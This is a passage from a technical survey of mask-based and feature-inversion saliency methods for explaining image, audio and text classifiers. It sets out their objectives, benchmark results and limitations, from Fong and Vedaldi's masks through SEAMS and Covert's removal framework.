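Choosing the smallest adequate area assumes that showing more of the picture does not lower the score. The ladybug photograph described earlier is an exception. Fong and colleagues tested the assumption on the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. In 98.45% of them, the score never fell as the area increased through the sizes below the chosen one. If they used the same six areas, a photograph with a chosen area of 5% or 10% had no pair of smaller areas to compare and passed automatically, so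 the figure may overstate the support for the assumption.

The same search also works on channels inside the network. Fong and colleagues learned masks with one value for each of the 528 channels in a layer of GoogLeNet, and in one example 25 channels were enough to reach the original class score.

### Training a second network to produce masks

The methods described so far start afresh for each photograph and need hundreds of steps. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network that takes a photograph and a class and outputs the mask in a single pass. It handles more than 100 photographs a second. Its training objective combines preservation and deletion:

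λ₁ TV(m) + λ₂ AV(m) − log f_c(Φ(x, m)) + λ₃ f_c(Φ(x, 1 − m))^λ₄

TV is the total variation, AV is the average mask value and f_c is the softmax probability. The third term is small when the kept region is enough to identify the class, and the fourth is small when the class score falls sharply without that region. The published weights are λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 10⁻³, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3. The exponent λ₄ strengthens the push to reduce probabilities that are already low. At a probability of 0.01, the slope of p^0.3 is about 7.5, compared with 1 for p.

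The masking network begins with a ResNet-50 whose weights, learned on ImageNet, stay fixed. The ResNet reduces the photograph to a coarse grid with a list of features in each cell. A filter then compares each cell with a learned vector for the requested class and weakens the cells that do not match. Further layers enlarge the result step by step, using finer feature maps from earlier in the ResNet to sharpen it. They produce a mask a quarter of the photograph's width and height, which is then enlarged.

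Artefacts are less likely here because one network must produce masks for 250,000 different training photographs and cannot easily fit a special pattern to each. Dabkowski and Gal also vary the fill at random, using a blurred copy of the photograph half the time and a random colour with added noise otherwise, so the masking network cannot adapt to a single type of fill.

This speed raises a doubt about what the masks explain, because the masking network no longer uses the classifier after training. For a new photograph, it outputs the region that would probably matter, based on the training photographs. If the classifier relies on something unusual in the new photograph, nothing corrects the mask. Dabkowski and Gal see this generality as an advantage, since they object that masks optimised for one photograph overfit to it. But the details of that photograph may be what matters to someone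 who wants to know why the classifier gave this particular answer.

A masking network can rely on general knowledge about objects. When Dabkowski and Gal always supplied the correct class, their network learned to ignore the class and mask the dominant object. They therefore supplied a false class 30% of the time and, in those cases, applied only the area penalty, which is lowest for an empty mask. This forced the network to use the class. In their examples, it returns an empty mask for "Irish setter" when the photograph contains no such dog.

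But the classifier plays no part in teaching the masking network to leave the mask empty when the requested class is absent. If the classifier mistakes a brown cushion for an Irish setter, an explanation should mark the cushion, but the masking network may leave the mask empty. It may therefore fail on exactly the errors that a developer would want to investigate.

Some evidence suggests that the classifier does influence the masks. Dabkowski and Gal trained separate masking networks for three classifiers, and the masks for AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, were larger than the others. The masks for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 were very similar. These two classifiers may use the same evidence, or their masks may agree because both masking networks contain the same pretrained ResNet. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images, a masking network with no pretraining also produced clear masks,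 so the method does not depend on pretraining. A masking network can still learn what objects look like during its own training, and Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that it might have its own biases.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, separated the two kinds of knowledge more directly. Their masking network takes the classifier's activations as input. They trained one version of it against a fixed classifier and another against a pool of 30 versions of a classifier that kept training on masked images. The pool makes artefacts harder for the masking network to exploit, because an artefact that distorts one version's output may not distort another's.

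The version trained against the pool drew better boxes around objects, with an error rate of 35.8% compared with 39.7%. But Phang and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate for interpreting a specific classifier, because it looks for regions that any classifier might use. Training with only ten photographs per class still gave an error rate of 38.5%. They conclude that this surprising result calls for re-examining both the methods and the metrics.

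### Input mask optimisation for text and images

More recent work has returned to optimising a mask for each input. MaRC (mask-based rationale creation), from Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, works on both text and images. It minimises

−L(Φ(x, m), c) + L(Φ(x, 1 − m), c) + penalties

where L is usually the logarithm of the class probability. Like the objective for the masking network, this combines preservation and deletion.

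What is new is how MaRC keeps the mask smooth. Each input element i, such as a word or a pixel, has a weight w_i and a width σ_i, and the mask value at j adds up the influence of all elements:

m_j = sigmoid(Σ_i w_i exp(−d(i, j)² / σ_i))

Here d is the distance between two elements, and the sigmoid function maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. With a width of 2, the starting value for text, a word passes 61% of its weight to each immediate neighbour and about 1% to each word three places away. A penalty favours large widths, but optimisation can still produce a small width where a sharp edge improves the objective enough to outweigh the penalty. The enlarged grid of 28 by 28 values does not allow the width to vary in this way.

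For text, the fill is the padding token, a placeholder that language models learn to ignore. For images, MaRC can average over several fills, so that a pixel isn't left out of the mask just because it matches one of them. The choice of L also affects the mask. When a vision transformer classified one animal, using the softmax probability as L produced a mask over only the head and tail, the parts that distinguish the class from others. Using a score based mainly on the class's own logit produced a mask over everything that indicated the animal.

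Brinner and Zarrieß tested the masks on 500 ImageNet photographs with two measures. To measure sufficiency, they kept only the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of the input and averaged the fall in the class probability. To measure comprehensiveness, they removed those same parts instead and averaged the fall again.

| Method | ResNet-101: sufficiency (lower is better) | ResNet-101: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Vision transformer: sufficiency | Vision transformer: comprehensiveness |
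|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.196 | 0.612 | 0.139 | 0.596 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.260 | 0.605 | 0.174 | 0.572 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.600 | 0.161 | 0.640 |
| Occlusion | 0.324 | 0.606 | 0.194 | 0.486 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.641 | 0.261 | 0.641 |

MaRC improves on the 2017 mask in every case, but on ResNet-101 its sufficiency is practically the same as Grad-CAM's. Integrated gradients does better than MaRC on comprehensiveness for both networks. The test resembles what MaRC optimises and uses the same kinds of fill, which probably helps MaRC's scores. MaRC takes about a minute per photograph.

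For text, Brinner and Zarrieß used BERT, a transformer language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. MaRC agreed best with the passages people had marked as reasons, with a word-level F1 score of 0.473 against 0.432 for occlusion. (F1 combines the share of selected words that are correct with the share of correct words selected.) MaRC's comprehensiveness was also higher, at 0.518 against 0.415, but occlusion had slightly better sufficiency, at 0.022 against 0.028. Leaving out the deletion term cut MaRC's comprehensiveness to 0.304. Explaining a longer text took two to three minutes. Brinner and Zarrieß chose the settings for text by how coherent the explanations looked, so part of the agreement with people may reflect that choice instead of how BERT classifies reviews.

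One suggested future use is in tasks that combine text and images. The search for a mask needs only a differentiable score, so it could use the probability of a chosen word, as Grad-CAM can, and learn one mask over the picture and another over a question about it.

### Training the classifier together with its mask

*Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (Formby, Wang and Smith, 2026) trains the masking network and the classifier at the same time. The masking network first replaces part of the photograph with random noise that has the same mean and standard deviation. A ResNet-18 then classifies both the masked and the complete photograph. The method therefore cannot explain an existing classifier, only the new one it trains.

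Training minimises the sum of five losses. Two are the classification errors on the masked and complete pictures, and a third is the total variation of the mask. The fourth compares the distribution of mask values with a target distribution with most values near 0 or 1. Formby and colleagues prefer this to a simple area penalty, which a network can reduce by dimming the whole picture evenly. The fifth penalises differences between the classifier's internal features for the two pictures, an idea that feature-inversion masks take much further.

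On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 70.22% accuracy, while the jointly trained classifier reached 69.76% on complete images and 68.02% on masked ones. The loss was greater on CIFAR-100, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, where accuracy fell from 75.47% to 67.04% with masks. When Formby and colleagues moved ImageNet objects onto unrelated backgrounds, masks raised accuracy to 59.97%, compared with 57.23% for the ordinary network.

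They also tested whether the masks describe the predictions on complete pictures. Starting from noise, they restored the pixels of 500 photographs in order of their mask values and averaged the class probability along the way. The average was 57.46% with the masks and 57.20% with occlusion maps, a difference too small to favour either method. Deleting the pixels in the same order gave a larger difference, with averages of 16.01% for the masks and 18.66% for occlusion, where lower is better.

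The target distribution works poorly when a picture is mostly empty. Ultrasound scans have large black areas, and masking those alone was nearly enough to meet the target, so the masks often kept the whole central part of the scan.

Formby and colleagues call the masks causally sufficient because the classifier can make its masked prediction from the masked picture alone. But the masking network takes the whole photograph as input and is trained alongside the classifier. It could in principle learn to encode a class in the outline of the mask, and the classifier could learn to decode it. The masked picture would still be sufficient for the prediction, but the prediction would depend partly on the mask's outline as well as on the visible pixels.

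## How a mask is derived by inverting the network's features

An output-optimised mask is optimised to preserve or sharply reduce a single number, the class score. The network computes thousands of activations before it produces that score, and these also carry information about what is in the input and where. Two methods published in 2018 derive masks from these activations. Both build on feature inversion, which reconstructs an input from its activations at a chosen layer. Mishra and colleagues reconstruct a spectrogram from the activations of a singing detector and turn the reconstruction into a mask. Du and colleagues look for a mask that leaves a photograph's activations nearly unchanged when applied to it.

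### Reconstructing an input from its features

Let h(x) be the list of activations at the chosen layer. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) start from random noise z and use gradient descent to minimise

‖h(z) − h(x)‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is small when z produces the same activations as the original input x. The penalty Ω grows with extreme pixel values and with large differences between neighbouring pixels. Without it, the search often produces a pattern that matches the activations but doesn't look like a photograph.

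Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, need neither the search nor a hand-written penalty. They train a second network, the decoder G, on many inputs x_i by minimising

Σ_i ‖x_i − G(h(x_i))‖²

The trained decoder reconstructs a new input in one pass. It has learned from the training data what inputs normally look like.

Many inputs can share the same activations, so the two methods may return different reconstructions. Suppose an input consists of two numbers and the layer keeps only their sum, which is 10. The pairs (10, 0), (5, 5) and (3, 7) all match. A search that penalises large values returns something close to (5, 5). If the only training pairs with this sum are (8, 2) and (6, 4), in equal numbers, a decoder returns their average, (7, 3), which minimises the squared error. The original pair may differ from both reconstructions.

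Deep layers lose more of the input than early ones because ReLUs discard negative values, max pooling keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, and training favours features that help to tell the classes apart. Du and colleagues write that reconstructions from the first few layers of an image classifier show almost all the detail in a photograph, while those from the last few show only rough shapes. Yet even the last fully connected layer of AlexNet preserves an object's colour and approximate position, according to a finding by Dosovitskiy and Brox that Mishra and colleagues cite.

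The layers above compute the prediction from h(x) alone, so a difference between two inputs cannot affect the prediction if the layer erases it. Both 2018 methods go further and use the information the layer keeps as a guide to what the prediction depends on.

### A mask from a reconstructed spectrogram

The singing detector that Mishra and colleagues studied has eight layers. Its last hidden layer reduces the spectrogram's 9,200 bins to 64 activations, from which the output layer predicts whether the excerpt contains singing. Mishra and colleagues trained a decoder to reverse this reduction, using about 100,000 excerpts from 61 pop songs. The decoder expands the 64 activations in several steps into a 128-by-128 grid, then crops the grid to the size of the spectrogram.

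To explain a prediction, the method then takes five steps.

1. Run the detector on the excerpt and record the 64 activations.
2. Feed them to the decoder, which returns a reconstructed spectrogram x*.
3. Rescale x* so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
4. Set the mask to 1 wherever the rescaled value reaches a threshold, and to 0 elsewhere.
5. Multiply the original spectrogram by the mask.

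The bins that remain are the explanation. Unlike SoundLIME, the method doesn't require the user to cut the excerpt into segments or choose how many to report, but the user does have to choose the threshold. Mishra and colleagues settled on 0.6, which kept about 45% of the bins on average. Higher thresholds gave smaller regions, but the detector's prediction changed more often when it received only those regions.

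In one example from Mishra and colleagues, the detector correctly classified an instrumental excerpt with 95.16% confidence, and the mask kept mainly the frequencies below about 900 Hz. Another excerpt has about 0.9 seconds of singing followed by 0.7 seconds of instruments. The detector labelled it "singing" with 80% confidence, and the mask kept frequencies between 300 and 1,500 Hz in the first second. The researchers take this as a sign that the detector used the singing rather than the instruments.

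### Whether a strong bin is an important one

The threshold step assumes that a bin with a high value in the reconstruction matters to the prediction. Mishra and colleagues call this assumption reasonable but do not derive it, and the way they train the decoder gives reason to doubt it.

The decoder minimises squared error, so its ideal output is the average of all the excerpts that share the same 64 activations. The reconstruction is therefore strong in any bin where those excerpts are usually loud. Many pop songs have a loud bass whether or not anyone is singing, and a decoder will reproduce it even if the detector ignores it. If a broken detector produced the same 64 activations for every excerpt, the best decoder would return the average training spectrogram. The threshold would still yield a mask, even though the prediction would not depend on the excerpt.

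The assumption also leaves out evidence that comes from a lack of sound. A detector might label an excerpt "instrumental" because the frequencies typical of a voice are quiet. The reconstruction has low values at those frequencies, so the mask removes them.

In the companion study *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model Through Feature Inversion*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018) trained decoders for every layer of a singing detector to see what each layer preserves. Mishra's thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Machine Listening* (2020), which includes this line of work, describes the reconstructions from the deepest hidden layer. Most of their energy was at higher frequencies for excerpts with singing and at lower frequencies for excerpts without it.

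This pattern could mean that the detector uses different frequencies in the two cases. But we would also expect it if the layer kept little beyond the class itself, because the decoder would then return a typical spectrogram for each class. The mask would then show which class the detector predicted, but not which part of this excerpt led to the prediction. The mask for the instrumental excerpt, which kept the low frequencies, is consistent with both explanations. The mask for the excerpt that begins with singing roughly followed the singing in time, which is evidence against a fixed template, but this is a single example. Comparing the masks of many excerpts with the same label would help to distinguish the two explanations, since masks that merely reproduced a template would hardly differ.

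### Matching features with a masked photograph

Du and colleagues began with Mahendran and Vedaldi's search and considered scoring each pixel by its relative difference from the reconstruction, (x − x*)/x. The resulting maps were noisy, and neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture could get very different scores. They therefore stopped searching over all possible pictures and considered only masked versions of the original photograph. With Φ(x, m) as the masking formula, the objective becomes

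‖h(Φ(x, m)) − h(x)‖² + α · (1/d) Σ_i m_i

where d is the number of mask values and α sets the price of keeping them. The matching error is zero if the mask keeps everything. The second term rewards a smaller mask, so the search should remove whatever the layer hardly registers.

This resembles the preservation objective, except that the masked photograph has to reproduce a whole layer of activations instead of one class score. Du and colleagues use the last pooling layer because the fully connected layers above it no longer record positions accurately. Mishra and colleagues invert a fully connected layer, which is another reason to be careful about the exact outlines of their masks. In VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, the last pooling layer has 7 by 7 cells and 512 channels, or 25,088 activations, so an artefact that raises one class score is unlikely to reproduce them all.

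A mask with a separate value for every pixel can still break up into disconnected patches. In preliminary tests, Du and colleagues found that smoothness penalties only partly solved this problem. They therefore build the mask out of the network's own feature maps:

m = Σ_k ω_k A^k, with every ω_k ≥ 0

Here A^k is the feature map of channel k in the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels of 14 by 14 cells. The method rescales the sum to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it smoothly to the size of the photograph. The search adjusts 512 weights instead of 50,176 pixel values. Because channels in deep layers tend to respond to things such as faces or buildings, their sums tend to have the shapes of objects and parts. But the mask can't show detail much finer than one cell, which is 16 pixels wide.

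Suppose a picture has four cells that contain, in order, sky, a zebra, an elephant and grass. One channel responds only to the zebra, with activations (0, 4, 0, 0), and another responds only to the elephant, with activations (0, 0, 4, 0). If both channels have a weight of 0.1, the weighted sum is (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0), and rescaling turns it into the mask (0, 1, 1, 0). If the zebra channel's weight falls to 0.05, the mask becomes (0, 0.5, 1, 0).

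The objective for the weights is

‖h(Φ(x, m)) − h(x)‖² + γ Σ_k ω_k

with γ = 10. Du and colleagues replace the charge for area with a charge for large weights, which is meant to leave only a few channels active. They start all the weights at 0.1, fill the removed parts with a blurred copy of the photograph, and take ten steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. After each step they set any negative weight to zero.

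The rescaling weakens the penalty on large weights, because halving all the weights halves the penalty but leaves the mask unchanged. The search can therefore reduce the penalty without making the mask smaller or simpler. In practice, the penalty's effect depends on which weights reach zero before the search stops. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so ten steps can take a weight from 0.1 to about 0 or about 0.2. This first stage therefore produces a sum of many feature maps with moderately different weights.

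### From every object to one class

Du and colleagues tried the method on a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, which VGG-19 labels "African elephant" with 95.3% confidence and "zebra" with 0.2%. The first stage marks both animals because its objective doesn't depend on a class. The network uses the last pooling layer's features to predict all 1,000 classes, so the layer contains strong activations for the zebra as well as the elephant. Removing the zebra would increase the matching error even if the elephant's score stayed the same.

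The first stage doesn't always mark every object. In a photograph of several cars, it mostly highlighted the one in the centre. Du and colleagues note that this car is enough for the classification, but it isn't obvious why the matching objective would lead to a mask that leaves out the others. The limited choice of masks or the short search may have caused this.

The second stage continues from the weights that the first stage found, but with a different objective:

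−f_c(Φ(x, m)) + λ f_c(Φ(x, 1 − m)) + δ Σ_k ω_k

Here f_c is the softmax probability of the chosen class, and λ and δ are both 1. The first term favours a mask that keeps this probability high, and the second favours one whose region lowers the probability when removed. The search takes 70 steps and halves the learning rate every ten. In the four-cell example with "elephant" as the class, it would push the zebra channel's weight towards zero. When the weight reaches zero, the mask is (0, 0, 1, 0).

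On the real photograph, the mask for "African elephant" covered mainly the head, ears and trunk, while the mask for "zebra" covered the body. The zebra mask marks the part of the photograph that would support "zebra" if the rest were blurred. It does not explain why the classifier gave "zebra" only 0.2%. The low score probably has a lot to do with the high logit for "African elephant".

The second objective no longer includes the matching error. The final mask is therefore optimised for the network's output, with the constraint that it must be a sum of feature maps, and feature inversion supplies only the starting weights. Running the second stage from equal weights and comparing the results could show how much the inversion contributes, but Du and colleagues do not report this comparison.

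### The difference from Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM also adds up feature maps from a late layer, so the two methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Grad-CAM takes each weight from the derivative of the class's logit, which describes the effect of a tiny change in the channel. Du and colleagues consider this way of combining the maps to be heuristic, because it doesn't test whether the highlighted region would reproduce the network's behaviour. They search for weights by repeatedly masking the photograph and rerunning the network.

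The methods also treat negative evidence differently. Suppose one channel responds equally to a cat and a dog, with activations (1, 1), and another responds only to the dog, with (0, 1). If the derivatives for "cat" are 1 and −1, Grad-CAM subtracts the second map from the first and gets (1, 0), which marks only the cat. Du and colleagues' mask can't subtract because its weights can't be negative. With weights a and b, the sum is (a, a + b), so the dog's value is always at least as high as the cat's. The second stage can separate two objects only if some channel responds more strongly to the one it should keep.

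Searching for the weights can help when the softmax probability or an activation has levelled off, because masking the object still changes the output. The two methods performed about equally well in a test of whether the highest point in the map fell on the right object.

### Information kept and information used

The main objection to feature-inversion masks is that a layer can keep information that the layers above it do not use. The class score is f_c(x) = r(h(x)), where h(x) is the output of the chosen layer and r represents all the layers above it. Mishra and colleagues' decoder and the first stage of Du and colleagues' method use h but not r. Swapping the singing detector's two outputs would reverse its predictions but leave the 64 activations, and therefore every mask, unchanged.

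The problem is serious because it can hide the kind of error that explanations should reveal. Suppose the classifier that identifies polar bears only by the snow also recognises many other animals. It may have channels that respond to fur and faces because it needs them for those animals. A polar bear would activate these channels strongly, and a mask that had to reproduce their activations would cover the bear. Someone looking at the mask would conclude that the classifier had recognised the bear.

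Du and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that the first stage uses only the first half of the network and should not serve as an explanation for end users, though it can help developers see what the network has extracted.

The second stage largely answers the objection, because it runs the whole network and measures the change in the class score. In the polar bear example, blurring the bear would barely change the score, while blurring the snow would lower it sharply. The weights of channels that respond to snow should therefore rise relative to the others. But keeping the bear visible doesn't lower the score, so only the penalty on large weights pushes down the weights of the bear's channels, and they may not reach zero before the search ends. A remaining highlight on an object is therefore weak evidence that the classifier used it.

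The method of Mishra and colleagues has no second stage. They feed the masked excerpts back to the detector to test whether the kept region is enough for the prediction, but they don't use the result to improve the mask.

### SEAMS: one search for scores and features

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduce a method that can preserve either a class score or internal features. This makes it possible to compare the two kinds of mask directly. SEAMS (sufficiency saliency via MSE-preservation soft-masks) minimises

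E‖g(T(x̃)) − g(x)‖² + λα

where x̃ is the masked photograph and g is whatever the user wants to preserve. T is a random change such as a crop, a rotation or a shift in colour, and E averages over these changes. They apply only to the masked photograph, so the mask has to work under a range of conditions. The budget α limits the average mask value, and the search adjusts it together with the mask.

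In a vision transformer, g can be the class probability, the vectors for all the image patches, or the CLS embedding, a single vector that summarises the whole image. The last two choices produce feature-inversion masks, as in the first stage of Du and colleagues' method, because the masked image has to reproduce internal features and the objective doesn't include a class.

Each pixel has an adjustable number ℓ, which SEAMS converts into a mask value in three steps:

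u = softplus(ℓ), ū = α · u / mean(u), m = clip(ū, 0, 1)

Softplus makes the values positive. The division sets their average to α, so one pixel's value can rise only if others fall. The last step caps the values at 1. Most values end up close to 0 or 1 without an extra penalty.

On ten photographs, a small vision transformer needed a budget of 0.017 to preserve the class probability, which stayed at 0.934 on average. Preserving the CLS embedding took 0.086, about five times as much, and gave a cosine similarity of 0.918 to the original embedding (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, the budgets were 0.012 for the class probability and 0.028 for the summary vector. The larger budgets for features are consistent with the objection that features contain more of the photograph than the class score requires. The comparison is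 rough because SEAMS uses λ = 2 for every target, while the errors for a probability and for a vector have different scales. The same λ may therefore give different degrees of accuracy.

The small budgets do not mean that the network could recognise the object from under 2% of the pixels alone. Where m is 0, SEAMS fills the picture with a mixture of two altered copies of the same photograph, one strongly distorted and one heavily blurred:

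α · x_distorted + (1 − α) · x_blurred

The distorted copy is meant to stop the search from relying on colours and textures that survive the blur. But with α = 0.017, it makes up only 1.7% of the fill, and the rest is the whole photograph, blurred. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore describe the marked pixels as sufficient only together with this fill.

The experiments compared SEAMS with nine other methods on two larger vision transformers, using the class probability as the target. One test removed pixels from least to most important and averaged the class probability along the way. The other kept only the most important 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from neighbouring values with added noise. The table gives results for SEAMS and five of the other methods, and higher numbers are better throughout. DAVE is a recent gradient method for vision transformers, and iGOS++ optimises a mask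 using integrated gradients.

| Method | ViT-B/16: average while removing pixels | ViT-B/16: top 10% kept | DeiT-III-B/16: average while removing pixels | DeiT-III-B/16: top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 74.2 | 71.6 | 76.3 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 56.4 | 62.1 | 58.9 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 42.8 | 65.3 | 45.1 |
| Extremal perturbations | 55.7 | 23.7 | 56.5 | 26.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 54.0 | 51.0 | 44.7 | 49.6 |
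| SmoothGrad | 40.2 | 14.3 | 45.1 | 13.5 |

SEAMS leads by a wide margin, but both tests give higher scores to regions that sustain the class score, which is what SEAMS optimises. Longer optimisation can also worsen the result. On the first 100 photographs, the score with the top 10% of pixels kept fell from 79.6 after 50 steps to 73.1 after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search makes the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer of the pixels that the test has to keep.

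In another test, they ranked pixels by each kind of SEAMS mask, then revealed them in that order on a grey background while measuring the small vision transformer's class probability. The probability averaged 0.822 for masks that preserved the class probability, 0.814 for those that preserved the CLS embedding, and 0.789 for those that preserved the patch vectors. These differences are small compared with the variation between photographs, so on ordinary pictures feature-preserving masks can find much the same evidence as a mask made for the class. The test doesn't show how feature-preserving masks behave on pictures where the network relies on something unexpected, such as the snow behind a bear.

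Masks for the small vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny had correlations of 0.27 to 0.33, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for repeated searches on the same network. Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that the two networks use different evidence. When they replaced all of a network's learned weights with random ones, the new masks had a correlation of 0.278 with the originals, about as low as the correlation between the two trained networks' masks. However, the regions marked for the two trained networks overlapped more, at about 12 to 13% of their combined area, compared with 4% for the trained and randomized networks.

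### Inversion without a class mask

Other recent work uses feature inversion to study what a layer contains, not to locate the evidence for a class. Its results still matter for the 2018 methods, which rely on deep layers discarding most irrelevant information.

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) reconstructs photographs from a classifier's last feature maps before pooling. An added, trained component uses these maps to steer a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The output is a realistic picture that should produce similar features, not a mask. Across 10,000 photographs per classifier, the reconstruction had the same top label as the original in 76% of cases for ConvNeXt, 63% for ResNet50 and 81% for SwinV2, a vision transformer.

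Many of the ConvNeXt and SwinV2 reconstructions closely resembled the originals, including their colours and fine details. If the last feature maps retain this much of a photograph, a mask must keep much of the photograph to reproduce them, and optimizing the mask to match them will do little to separate evidence from background. But some of the detail may come from the diffusion model, which has learned what photographs look like.

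Agreement on the label is weaker evidence for accurate inversion than it may appear. When Neukirch and colleagues gave the generator only a class name, ResNet50 recognised the class in 68% of the pictures, compared with 63% agreement for pictures reconstructed from ResNet50's own features. The two figures measure slightly different things, however.

The study also steered the generator with the average of the feature maps over all positions, and agreement on the top label fell to 18% for ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt's final layers classify using only this average, so it contains everything needed for the original label, even though the generator could not turn it into a picture with that label. A poor reconstruction therefore does not prove that the information is missing. The full feature maps also record where each feature occurred, but the final layers do not use this, since shuffling the cells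 leaves the average unchanged. A good reconstruction can therefore show an arrangement of objects that is encoded at this layer but not used by the layers above it.

An extension called FeatInv-Viz produces a kind of mask for a concept inside the network rather than for a class. It reduces one component of the features to 25% of its strength, then generates pictures from the original and the altered features with the same random seed. The median difference over five such pairs shows which parts of the picture change, and a threshold hides the unaffected parts. For photographs of indigo buntings, a species of bird, the three components corresponded roughly to the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches.

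Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, asked how far a layer's activations can be moved before the original input becomes unrecoverable. They added noise to the activations for 64 photographs, then searched for an input that matched the altered activations. From the lower layers of VGG-19, they recovered the photographs almost exactly even when the correlation between the original and altered activations was 0.3. Results were similar for the lower to middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP, both vision transformers. At this level of noise, they also recovered the words almost perfectly from the lower layers of the text models BERT and OPT-350m, but less accurately from GPT-2.

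Many sets of activations can thus lead back to one input. The study yields no mask, but it is a reason to be cautious about the matching error that Du and colleagues minimise, because two sets of activations can be far apart even when little information about the input has been lost. This is less of a concern in the highest layers, where Du and colleagues apply their method, because the tolerance was smaller there.

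Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, objects to searching for an input that matches the features. When many inputs match, the result depends on the starting point and the penalty, and may have little to do with the input that produced the features. Shu instead works backwards through the network from the selected features, using the derivatives at the original input.

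Ordinary backpropagation is not enough for this, because it does not estimate the activations of the layer below. Suppose a layer doubles its input, so that an activation of 3 becomes 6. Sending the value 6 backwards multiplies it by the derivative, 2, and gives 12 instead of 3. Multiplying by 1/4 repairs the result, and for this layer the same factor works for every input. In a real network the factor becomes a matrix G, which Shu calculates from a set of calibration inputs:

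G = S_HR (S_RR + λI)⁻¹

S_HR measures how the true activations vary with the backpropagated signals, S_RR measures how those signals vary with each other, I is the identity matrix, and λ keeps the calculation stable. In layers such as attention, whose behaviour depends on the input, a single matrix can't fit every input exactly. The method therefore passes its estimate forwards through the derivatives, measures the mismatch with the layer above, and applies a second matrix to correct for it. Repeating this layer by layer carries the estimate back to the input.

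The output is a picture of what the selected features represent, not a mask, and Shu doesn't treat it as evidence that the network used those features. The method does avoid the template problem of a trained decoder, because its matrices add no constant term, so the reconstruction is zero when the selected features are all zero.

Shu tests whether features matter by altering them inside the network and measuring how far the prediction changes. In all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size, altering groups of features with a strong positive influence on the prediction caused larger drops than altering random groups of the same size. Mishra and colleagues had hoped a single reconstruction would show both what a group of features responds to and whether the prediction depends on it. Shu uses the picture for the first question and the intervention for the second.

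Shu also applied the method to GPT-2 small, a language model, where the reconstruction assigns a strength to each word. When a sentence contained a cue to the meaning of a later word, the cue received 0.190 more strength than a random word (95% confidence interval 0.096 to 0.297). This result comes from the layer with the strongest effect in an exploratory analysis, so it probably overstates the effect at a layer chosen in advance.

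## What theory establishes about the methods

Occlusion, LIME, RISE and the mask methods all hide parts of an input and measure how the network's output changes. Covert and colleagues express the three choices behind such methods as functions, so that the methods can be compared precisely. Let D be the set of all d parts of an input and S the set of parts that stay visible.

1. Removal: a function F(x_S) gives the network's output when only S is visible. If F removes features completely, its value cannot depend on what the hidden parts contained. A constant fill satisfies this condition, but blur does not, because smooth areas survive it.
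2. Behaviour: a function u(S) assigns one number to each choice of visible parts. This is usually the class score, but it could also be the classifier's error or an activation in a hidden layer.
3. Summary: u has 2^d values, far too many to show anyone, so the method condenses them into a score for each part or a single set of important parts.

The methods below all watch the class score and differ in the other two choices.

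| Method | Replacement for hidden parts | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | constant | fall in u when one part disappears |
| LIME for images | constant | weights of a linear model fitted to u |
| RISE | constant | average of u over the masks that keep a part |
| Fong and Vedaldi's deletion mask | blur | small set whose removal makes u low |
| Extremal perturbations | blur | set of fixed size that makes u highest |
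| Dabkowski and Gal's masking network | blur or random colour | split into a set with high u and a set with low u |

Some of these summaries are special cases of others. If LIME counts only the complete picture and the pictures with one part missing, its weights equal the occlusion scores. If it counts every combination of parts equally, each weight is the average change in u from adding that part, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value.

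Covert and colleagues also argue that one removal rule has a better foundation than the rest. If a classifier's output is the probability of a class given the whole picture, then its output for part of the picture should be the average over everything the hidden part might plausibly contain:

F(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Other rules can break the laws of probability. This average is hard to compute for photographs, however, and a generative fill only approximates it.

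Gradients fit the framework badly because they measure the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input, not of hiding part of it. Integrated gradients moves from a baseline to the full image, but it fades every pixel equally at each point in between, so no intermediate image shows some parts and hides others.

Feature matching fits the framework better. With u(S) = −‖h(x_S) − h(x)‖², the first stage of Du and colleagues' method looks for a small set S with high u(S), but only approximately, because it fills hidden regions with a blurred image and restricts the mask to sums of feature maps. Mishra and colleagues' spectrogram masks fall outside the framework because the decoder and the threshold determine the mask before anything is hidden from the detector.

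### Four regions and several correct answers

Suppose a picture has four regions, A, B, C and D. The class score is 0.9 if A, B or both are visible, plus 0.05 if C is visible. D has no effect, so the complete picture scores 0.95.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How far does the score fall if only this region is hidden? | A 0, B 0, C 0.05, D 0 |
| What is the smallest region that keeps the score at 0.9? | A alone, or B alone |
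| What is the smallest deletion that takes the score below 0.1? | A with B |
| How much of the score does each region earn on average (Shapley value)? | A 0.45, B 0.45, C 0.05, D 0 |
| What is the average score when this region is visible (RISE)? | A 0.925, B 0.925, C 0.725, D 0.7 |
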